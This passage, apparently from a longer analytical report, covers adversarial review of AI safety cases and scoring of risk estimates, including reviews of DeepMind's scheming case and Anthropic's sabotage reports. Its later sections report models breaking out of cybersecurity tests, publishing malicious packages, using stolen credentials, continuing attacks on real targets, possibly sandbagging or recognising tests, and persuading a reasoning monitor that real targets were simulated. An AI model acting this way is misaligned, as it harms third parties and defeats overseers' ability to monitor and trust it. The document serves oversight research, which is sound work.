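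Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a quick review from a deep one. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet achievable and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Stating the level of each review would have helped readers in October and November, when METR published two reviews of the same risk report but had very different access for each.

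To keep auditors honest, the proposal includes a nonprofit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The body is modeled on the board that oversees accountants in the United States. It could send a second team to repeat part of an audit without warning, which is the kind of spot check the Gujarat experiment relied on.

Cotra doubts that auditing is the right goal yet. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that outsiders should instead investigate and publish new evidence. Apollo Research prefers that evaluators test specific safety claims. Both approaches need similar access, but the right to publish matters even more for Cotra's, because an investigation adds little to public knowledge if its evidence stays secret.

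The last of the five terms is whether a company can drop the outsider, and American securities law has a simple rule for this. A listed company that changes its accountant must disclose the change within four business days, along with whether the accountant resigned or was dismissed and any recent disagreements. The former accountant then writes a letter saying whether the disclosure is accurate. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its evaluators now. It could still replace a strict evaluator, but it would have to do so publicly, and the evaluator would have the right to reply.

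## Adversarial review of the safety argument

A reviewer with full access and a guaranteed right to publish can still approve a bad argument. Developers write safety cases to convince people, and someone who checks only that each step leads to the next will often be convinced. In an *adversarial review*, the reviewers' task is to find where the argument fails.

### How to attack a safety case

The reviewer first restates the main claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "The model is safe to release" is too vague to challenge. The company in the invented example could instead claim that outside groups have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic biological attack that depends on the model. The reviewer can then ask which groups the company counted and how many deaths make an attack catastrophic.

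Reviewers next list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt each claim in the argument. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that a filter was off for a month. An *undercutting* defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the testers who failed to beat the filter had never attacked one before, their failure is weak evidence that the filter is good.

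For each piece of evidence, the reviewer asks how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. A test that a dangerous model would pass as easily as a safe one provides almost no evidence of safety, however well the company ran it. The company then replies to the defeaters, and the reviewer records which ones remain and how much each could change the estimate.

### Attacking the claim about the filter

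In the invented example, the company halved a group's chance of getting past the safeguards from 0.2 to 0.1 because of a new filter. Suppose its evidence is that 20 hired testers attacked the filter and two got through. That result could also have occurred if the true chance were still 0.2, so the reviewer compares the two possibilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{2 of 20} \mid 0.1)}{P(\text{2 of 20} \mid 0.2)} = \frac{0.1^2 \times 0.9^{18}}{0.2^2 \times 0.8^{18}} \approx 2.1$$

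The test favours the new figure over the old one by only about two to one. The reviewer then looks for assumptions the company needs but hasn't stated.

| Assumption | Defeater | Company's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter checks every conversation | Some types of account may bypass it | Staff send test messages through every type of account each day, and the filter blocks them | Resolved |
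| The filter stops tricks that are new to it | Engineers may have built it from these testers' earlier tricks | A fresh team gets through equally often | Resolved |
| The testers are as skilled as a real group | A group may recruit someone better | Two of the testers have beaten other companies' filters | Partly resolved |
| A group tries only once | A group that fails can return with a new approach | None | Remains |

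If a group makes two independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost the old figure. The company's final estimate then rises from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 8,400, which is over the limit. The reviewer has accepted all three of the company's other changes, but this one unanswered defeater still blocks the launch. The company could start closing accounts after a failed attack, but it would have to show that a group can't just open a new one.

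### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming against its developers. They claimed that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of itself and its circumstances, so lacking either would be enough to make it safe in this respect. They then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

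*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers challenged this argument, each working about a day a week for three months. Each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them. They checked the definitions and the logic, independently worked out how a model could cause severe harm, and compared the evidence with what they would expect if the claims were false. They then wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments for why the safety case might not justify using the model.

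Many of the gaps the reviewers found were in the main claim. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory people might connect to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

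The reviewers also attacked the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

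Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't refute the premise. The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample. It was an accident, but a model could make a similar change on purpose and pass it off as a mistake, which would take much less skill than a long secret campaign.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in actual use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly.

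Part of this criticism may be harsher than the safety case deserved. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had written it as exploratory research. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had some of the missing documents but not published them. They praised DeepMind's openness and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

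They advise developers to give reviewers a description of the system and its surroundings, the hazard analysis, and a statement of which parts of the argument are weakest. Reviewers should form their own view of the hazards and weak points before reading the developer's. The team spent much of its time filling gaps in the case. With closer contact, it could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

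### Two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic arranged much closer contact when it assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes two parallel reviews, one by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. Both teams saw evidence that the public didn't, and both agreed that the risk was very low but doubted parts of the argument.

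METR used a list of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic's staff read for signs of bad intentions. If training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, it might have learned to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence of innocent aims. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

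Anthropic blamed the wrong answer on miscommunication between its staff. So the people who wrote the report had sincerely relied on a false assumption, and a reviewer who accepted their first answer would have relied on it too. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account wasn't substantially different. METR acknowledged that it had taken many statements on trust and that its methods wouldn't stop a developer determined to game the review.

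An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, even though METR had added some new ones. One remaining significant issue was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, in which case it could have behaved well only because someone was testing it. METR still thought the risk was low, largely because the model had limited abilities.

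The internal team's effect is harder to identify. Bowman (2025) says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this team had all the same information as the authors, checked their facts and redid many of the analyses. It disputed some of the framing but not the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues credit both teams, together with the work of drafting, with substantial changes to their list of threats and with changes in how Anthropic trains its models. They also found some problems without reviewers. While gathering information for the report, for example, they found a fault in file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine pathways to catastrophe.

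An internal team knows whom to ask and needs no special permission, while an outside team has less to lose by disagreeing. The two can also show how much both have missed, if they work separately. Suppose the internal team finds 12 flaws, the outside team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The outside team has found half of the internal team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws there are:

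$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four probably remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same flaws, or if one has read the other's list. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR started work. That probably saved METR's small team a lot of time, but it means nobody can treat the two sets of objections as independent.

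### A company's own model as reviewer

For its August 2026 report, Anthropic added a new kind of reviewer, its own model Mythos 5. According to Constantin, the company gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. The report's contents page shows that Mythos 5 is also one of the two main models the section assesses.

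The review began by disclosing this conflict and called the section candid and largely faithful. It then made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The first was that one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, letting some test material in. The third was that Anthropic had redacted all of one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, when it could have removed only the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

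The model's favourable verdict is very weak evidence that it isn't scheming. A well-behaved model might approve an accurate report, but a scheming model would also have a strong reason to approve a report that found scheming unlikely. The model's criticisms are more useful because staff can verify them without trusting it, for example by checking whether test data leaked into training. However, a scheming model could still raise a few real but harmless problems to look candid while not mentioning a serious one.

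So a company can use its own model to find defeaters but not to certify that none remain. It could measure the model's thoroughness by deleting mentions of known problems from a copy of the draft and counting how many the model notices are missing. This would test ability more than honesty, since a scheming model could report these omissions too. The company could also download another developer's open-weight model and run it on its own machines as a second reviewer. That model would have gone through different training, and the company wouldn't have to send confidential material to a rival.

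### Assigned and sincere dissent

Companies that can't find a sceptic sometimes appoint a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on decision making found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised a proposal than when they only received an expert's recommendation. The advantage was less clear for *dialectical inquiry*, in which someone also develops an opposing proposal from contrary assumptions. This suggests that a reviewer can help by criticising a risk estimate without producing a rival one.

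Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared appointed critics with real ones in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Group members produced more and better ideas when one of them sincerely disagreed than when one was assigned to play devil's advocate. This held even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately held the view they were arguing.

The two findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no organised criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared them with people who sincerely disagreed. An appointed critic is better than none, but a company should look first for someone who doubts that the model is safe. It could ask staff for anonymous risk estimates and invite those who gave the highest ones to join the review. These people may lean towards high estimates, so they should look for defeaters and not set the final figure.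 Nemeth and colleagues measured the ideas people came up with, and more ideas may not make an estimate of a rare catastrophe more accurate.

### When the two sides still disagree

Sincere critics may not persuade anyone, even after long discussion. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. After eight weeks, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

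The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. The groups disagreed less about the next thousand years, over which the worried group put the chance of extinction or some other severe harm to humanity from AI at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. So part of the disagreement was about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

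A test can sometimes settle a narrow dispute, such as one about a single model's filter. But a company shouldn't require agreement to finish a review, because the more patient or more senior side would then tend to win. The reviewer and the author can instead each write down their estimate and the result that would change it most. For example, if they disagree about whether a group would try again after a failed attack, they can look at how often banned users of other services open new accounts.

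### Reviews that come too late

A review can become a formality if the company has already decided what to do. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and finished the pilot report in late October. Anthropic (2025) stated that its policy didn't yet require the report, so no launch depended on what the reviewers found. That was reasonable for a trial run, and the review still led to corrections. But reviewers have less reason to press objections that they know can't delay a launch, and the company has less reason to answer them.

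The obvious remedy is to finish the review before the decision and require the people who approve the launch to answer each remaining defeater in writing, but this is difficult because reviews and reports take a long time. One round of review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and Anthropic needed about six months to produce its pilot. Bowman expects later reports to go faster because much of the material can be reused. While a model is still in training, a company could have reviewers check the lasting parts of its argument, such as how its monitoring works and who responds to an alarm. In the weeks before launch, they would then only need to check the test results and any recent changes.

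Publishing reviewers' objections to the first draft as well as the final one would let outsiders see whether the company had taken them into account. METR (2026) did part of this with its two reviews of Anthropic's February report, adding an appendix on how the reviews differed. If ten reviews of a company's reports led to no change in any estimate, safeguard or launch date, readers could reasonably suspect that the reviews were only for show.

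### Reviewers who start from the author's list

A reviewer who begins with the company's list of threats may check every item carefully and still not notice a missing one. METR worked through the nine pathways in Anthropic's pilot report and agreed with the company's conclusion about each. For two of them, it thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that a model could steer safety researchers towards unproductive work without botching any experiment. But Anthropic had limited the report to harm caused mainly by a model's own actions, and METR reviewed it within that limit.

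The team that reviewed DeepMind's case made its own list of pathways and found some that the original argument didn't clearly cover. For instance, a person could misuse a model that was also scheming, or an unreliable model could do severe damage without being misaligned. A company might fairly answer that it covers some of these threats in other documents. It would then have to name those documents so the reviewers could check whether any threat had been left out of all of them.

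Reviewers should therefore write their list before they open the safety case. This takes longer, and they will sometimes waste effort on a threat the company dealt with years ago. If the budget allows only one person to do this, that person should stay away from the company's briefings until the list is finished.

### Objections without end

A reviewer can always think of another defeater, so a determined one could block every launch. The DeepMind reviewers listed as a gap the lack of proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, but probably no developer could prove that for any capable model today. They also argued that behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. They may be right, but that objection applies to releasing almost any advanced model, and executives need to know when a reviewer's objection is that general.

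The method they used gives a partial answer. It requires that no *credible* doubt remain that could change the conclusion, so a reviewer can set aside doubts that are far-fetched or too small to matter. METR sorted its objections similarly, calling an issue "critical" only if it was likely to affect the report's key conclusion. None of the 12 issues in its final review of the pilot met that standard.

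With numbers, the invented company can say how large a doubt must be to block the launch. Its estimate of 1 in 16,000 would have to rise by 60 percent to reach the limit, so a defeater that could add at most 10 percent doesn't block the launch by itself. Five such defeaters together would, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. The reviewer should therefore keep a running total, or the company could dismiss each objection as too small even when together they use up its margin.

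Even a doubt that nobody can resolve can go into the total. Suppose the company has dealt with the problem of repeated attempts, and the reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model was sandbagging when novices used it in the laboratory trial. If it was, its chance of supplying what a group was missing might be 0.5 instead of 0.05. The third factor becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.0725$$

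and the whole estimate rises to about 1 in 11,000. The company can still launch without having proved that its model wasn't sandbagging, but a further defeater that added just over 10 percent would stop it.

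## Checking estimates against later events

Later events are unlikely to show whether a company has underestimated the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a company launches a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 11,000 a year, when the true risk is 1 in 500. There would still be a 98 percent chance of the model running for ten years without a catastrophe.

### How many quiet years it takes

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out what a run without accidents can show. If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

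$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support an estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year with 95 percent confidence, a company therefore needs about 30,000 *model-years* without a catastrophe, where one model-year is one model in use for one year. A company with 20 models in use would take about 1,500 years to reach that total. By the same rule, the space shuttle's first 24 flights supported only the claim that the risk was below about 1 in 8 per flight.

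The rule also works only if the risk is the same every year. AI models get more capable and attackers learn, so a year without incident with an old model is weak evidence about the risk from a new one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, as the loss of Challenger was, but labs want to check their estimates before one happens.

### Scoring the inputs

Labs can check some of the inputs to a risk estimate within months. Estimators can forecast whether a filter will fail, when a model will pass a certain test, or how many security incidents the lab will find. Later results showed that the forecasting panels on biological risk were wrong about the virology test and the laboratory trial.

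A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an estimator at the invented company privately thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the filter will fail in the next six months. If the estimator is right about that, the expected scores for reporting 20 percent and for shading it to 5 percent are

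$$\text{honest: } 0.2 \times (0.2-1)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.2-0)^2 = 0.16$$

$$\text{shaded: } 0.2 \times (0.05-1)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.05-0)^2 = 0.1825$$

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A carelessly chosen rule can reward them for reporting something else. If the company used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the risk was 20% would expect a score of 0.32 for reporting 20% and a lower, better score of 0.2 for reporting zero.

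A single forecast reveals little, because a filter with a 20 percent chance of failing will usually work even if the estimator put that chance at 5 percent. Suppose the estimator gives 5 percent for each of 20 independent events whose true chance is 20 percent. At least four of them will happen about 59 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent if the true chance were 5 percent. Twenty forecasts would therefore have a reasonable chance of showing that the estimates were too low.

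The Brier score is almost useless for judging estimates of the catastrophe itself. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, reporting 1 in 10,000 worsens the expected score by less than one millionth. A good record of predictions about filters also doesn't show that someone is right about the factors nobody can check, such as the chance that an attack succeeds on a catastrophic scale.

### How bank regulators count exceptions

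Bank regulators also check a frequent event in place of a rare one. Banks forecast a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. *Backtesting* compares these forecasts with the bank's actual daily results, and each day with a larger loss than forecast is an *exception*. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank generally had to hold capital of at least three times its average reported loss level, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions over 250 trading days.

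| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is faulty. The Committee's newer rules keep these zones but use multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

A bank with an accurate model expects 2.5 exceptions and has about an 11 percent chance of getting five or more through bad luck. But a bank whose losses exceed the reported level on 2 days in 100, twice as often as it claims, still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. A bank can therefore understate its risk a little and often escape a penalty. Banks short of capital understated their trading risk while regulators were backtesting them.

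Counting exceptions also doesn't measure how large the losses were. A loss just over the reported level and one ten times as large each count as one exception, although only the second might ruin the bank. A few calm years can put a bad model in the green zone. And a good score on losses that occur two or three times a year is weak evidence that the model is right about a crash that occurs once in thirty years.

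An AI company could backtest its filters by forecasting each day how many planted requests will get through, then sending them from every type of account. It would have hundreds of results within a year. Like the banks' regulators, it would learn much more about ordinary failures than about the worst ones, and nothing about any type of account it left out.

### Eleven months without filters

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic overlooked the accounts that contractors use to converse with models and rate their answers. It later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". All of these platforms lacked Anthropic's biological-weapons filters from May 2025 until April 2026. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

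The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Nobody could find the suspicious conversations without checking the raw transcripts. A company that counted logged alerts would have found none on these platforms and might have taken that as a good sign.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. One reason, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that meaningful help with a biological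 weapon would take sustained exchanges over weeks.

The check was weakest for red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker could hide most easily. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. By the rule of three, finding nothing concerning in 30 random transcripts is compatible with up to about a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts being concerning. Reading all the red-teaming transcripts would have taken little effort compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

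In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" after discovering that it had wrongly assumed the filters covered the relevant traffic. No attack had shown the original rating to be wrong. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but it came too late to delay any launch that the original rating had supported. The original rating also can't be scored against this discovery, because the February report didn't estimate the probability of such a gap. If it had put the probability at 1 percent, the forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible.

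### What earlier reports had said about break-ins

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests provide a second check. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic found them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

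In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site that programmers install code from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued the attack.

Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder versions of this behaviour. The company cites Claude Fable 5, which found excuses for fixing prices in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview, which searched a computer's processes for users' credentials. So Anthropic had identified the kind of problem but not how serious it could become. It acknowledges that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave conflicting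 evidence about whether the targets were real and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

As far as Anthropic's account shows, none of those documents gave a probability for a break-in, so the incidents can't show that a particular forecast was too low. They do count against any argument that relied on audits to reveal such behaviour or on monitoring to catch it. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that its monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2 percent. If transcripts are sampled at random at that rate, the chance of picking at least one of the six runs involved in the first three incidents is about 1.2 percent.

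In the July report, Anthropic also wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this reading in September, less than six weeks later. It had taken the models' stated beliefs at face value, and now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

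Another July claim was that the most recent of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models might behave better. Researchers later reran that model from points in the same transcript, and most of the time it continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. An estimator who scored the model on that single run would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so a record of incidents should include reruns where they are possible.

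The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic also found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated. If a company relied on that monitor, its incident count could fall because its models had become more persuasive.

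Even with a complete count, an estimator would have to choose what to divide it by. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access, and the models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten runs, or about 1 in 12. Both figures are correct, so an estimator who wanted a low number could use the first.

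Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of the runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. Each estimator could write down the rate they expect for the next model before it is tested. They could then check their estimates within days, although Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

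### What Anthropic's policy requires it to revisit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each risk report to revisit the internal deployments made since the last report and noteworthy changes in safeguards, including how those changes affected the overall risk. The company must also report changes to its safety roadmap (a published list of goals) and any goals it missed.

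The rule on safeguards covers cases like the missing filters. But Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy, and it can report only those it has found. The policy doesn't require it to search for them on a schedule, and it found the break-ins only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to score its earlier estimates. A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A company could follow every procedure, publish estimates that were consistently too low, and still pass the review. The roadmap comes closer, since Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and keeps old versions online, but those grades measure whether the company carried out its plans, not whether it judged the risk correctly.

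Anthropic has begun to publish reports of smaller problems between risk reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website and another getting round a restriction on data. The company says the cases had minimal impact. Minor incidents are useful for scoring risk estimates because there are more of them than serious ones, provided the company applies the same reporting criteria every time.

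### A record sorted by estimator

Some of the material for a public record already exists.

| Date | Estimator | Judgment | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues | Sabotage risk from the models of summer 2025 is very low | The known break-ins involved later models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Risk from chemical and biological weapons is very low | Anthropic changed this to "low" after finding the missing filters |
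| February 2026 | Anthropic | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Anthropic found a break-in from January by an early version |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | The break-ins are closer to an operational failure | Anthropic withdrew this in September |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Its models have not crossed the threshold for automated research | METR found it plausible that they had |

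No one can score the judgments in this table, because none is a probability of something that observers could later check. The last entry may never have a clear answer, since METR's view is another judgment, not an outcome. Most entries also name only the company. Four named authors wrote the 2025 pilot report, and three people signed METR's October review, but METR published its November review under its own name alone.

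Sorting estimates by person matters because a company's average can hide the difference between a careful forecaster and one who is always too optimistic. People also change employers, and their record should follow them. A company worried about exposing its staff to pressure could give each estimator a permanent code and let an outside body hold the names.

Each entry would need the date, the exact event, the period and a probability, along with forecasts of the estimate's inputs that someone can check sooner. It should also state what the estimator had seen and whether they knew the launch plan. METR's report on four companies already gives an assessment window and a statement about redactions, and an individual's entry could include both. If the estimator later revises the probability, the new figure should appear beside the old one. The record also needs a place for events that no forecast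 covered, since the missing filters would otherwise not have affected anyone's score.

Someone other than the estimator should decide whether a forecast came true. A person who has forecast no filter failures has a reason not to look for any, so the record should name who will search, where and for how long. For the break-ins, Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. Labs could use a similar arrangement to check routine forecasts.

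Estimators could still improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Someone who correctly gives a 5 percent chance to each of many unlikely failures will average a Brier score of about 0.05, while someone equally accurate about events with even odds will average 0.25. Comparing scores is fair when everyone, including company staff and outsiders, has answered the same questions. If each risk report came with ten questions for everyone to answer and the company published two reports a year, each estimator would have 20 scored forecasts after a year, enough to detect the shading in the earlier example a little more than half the time.
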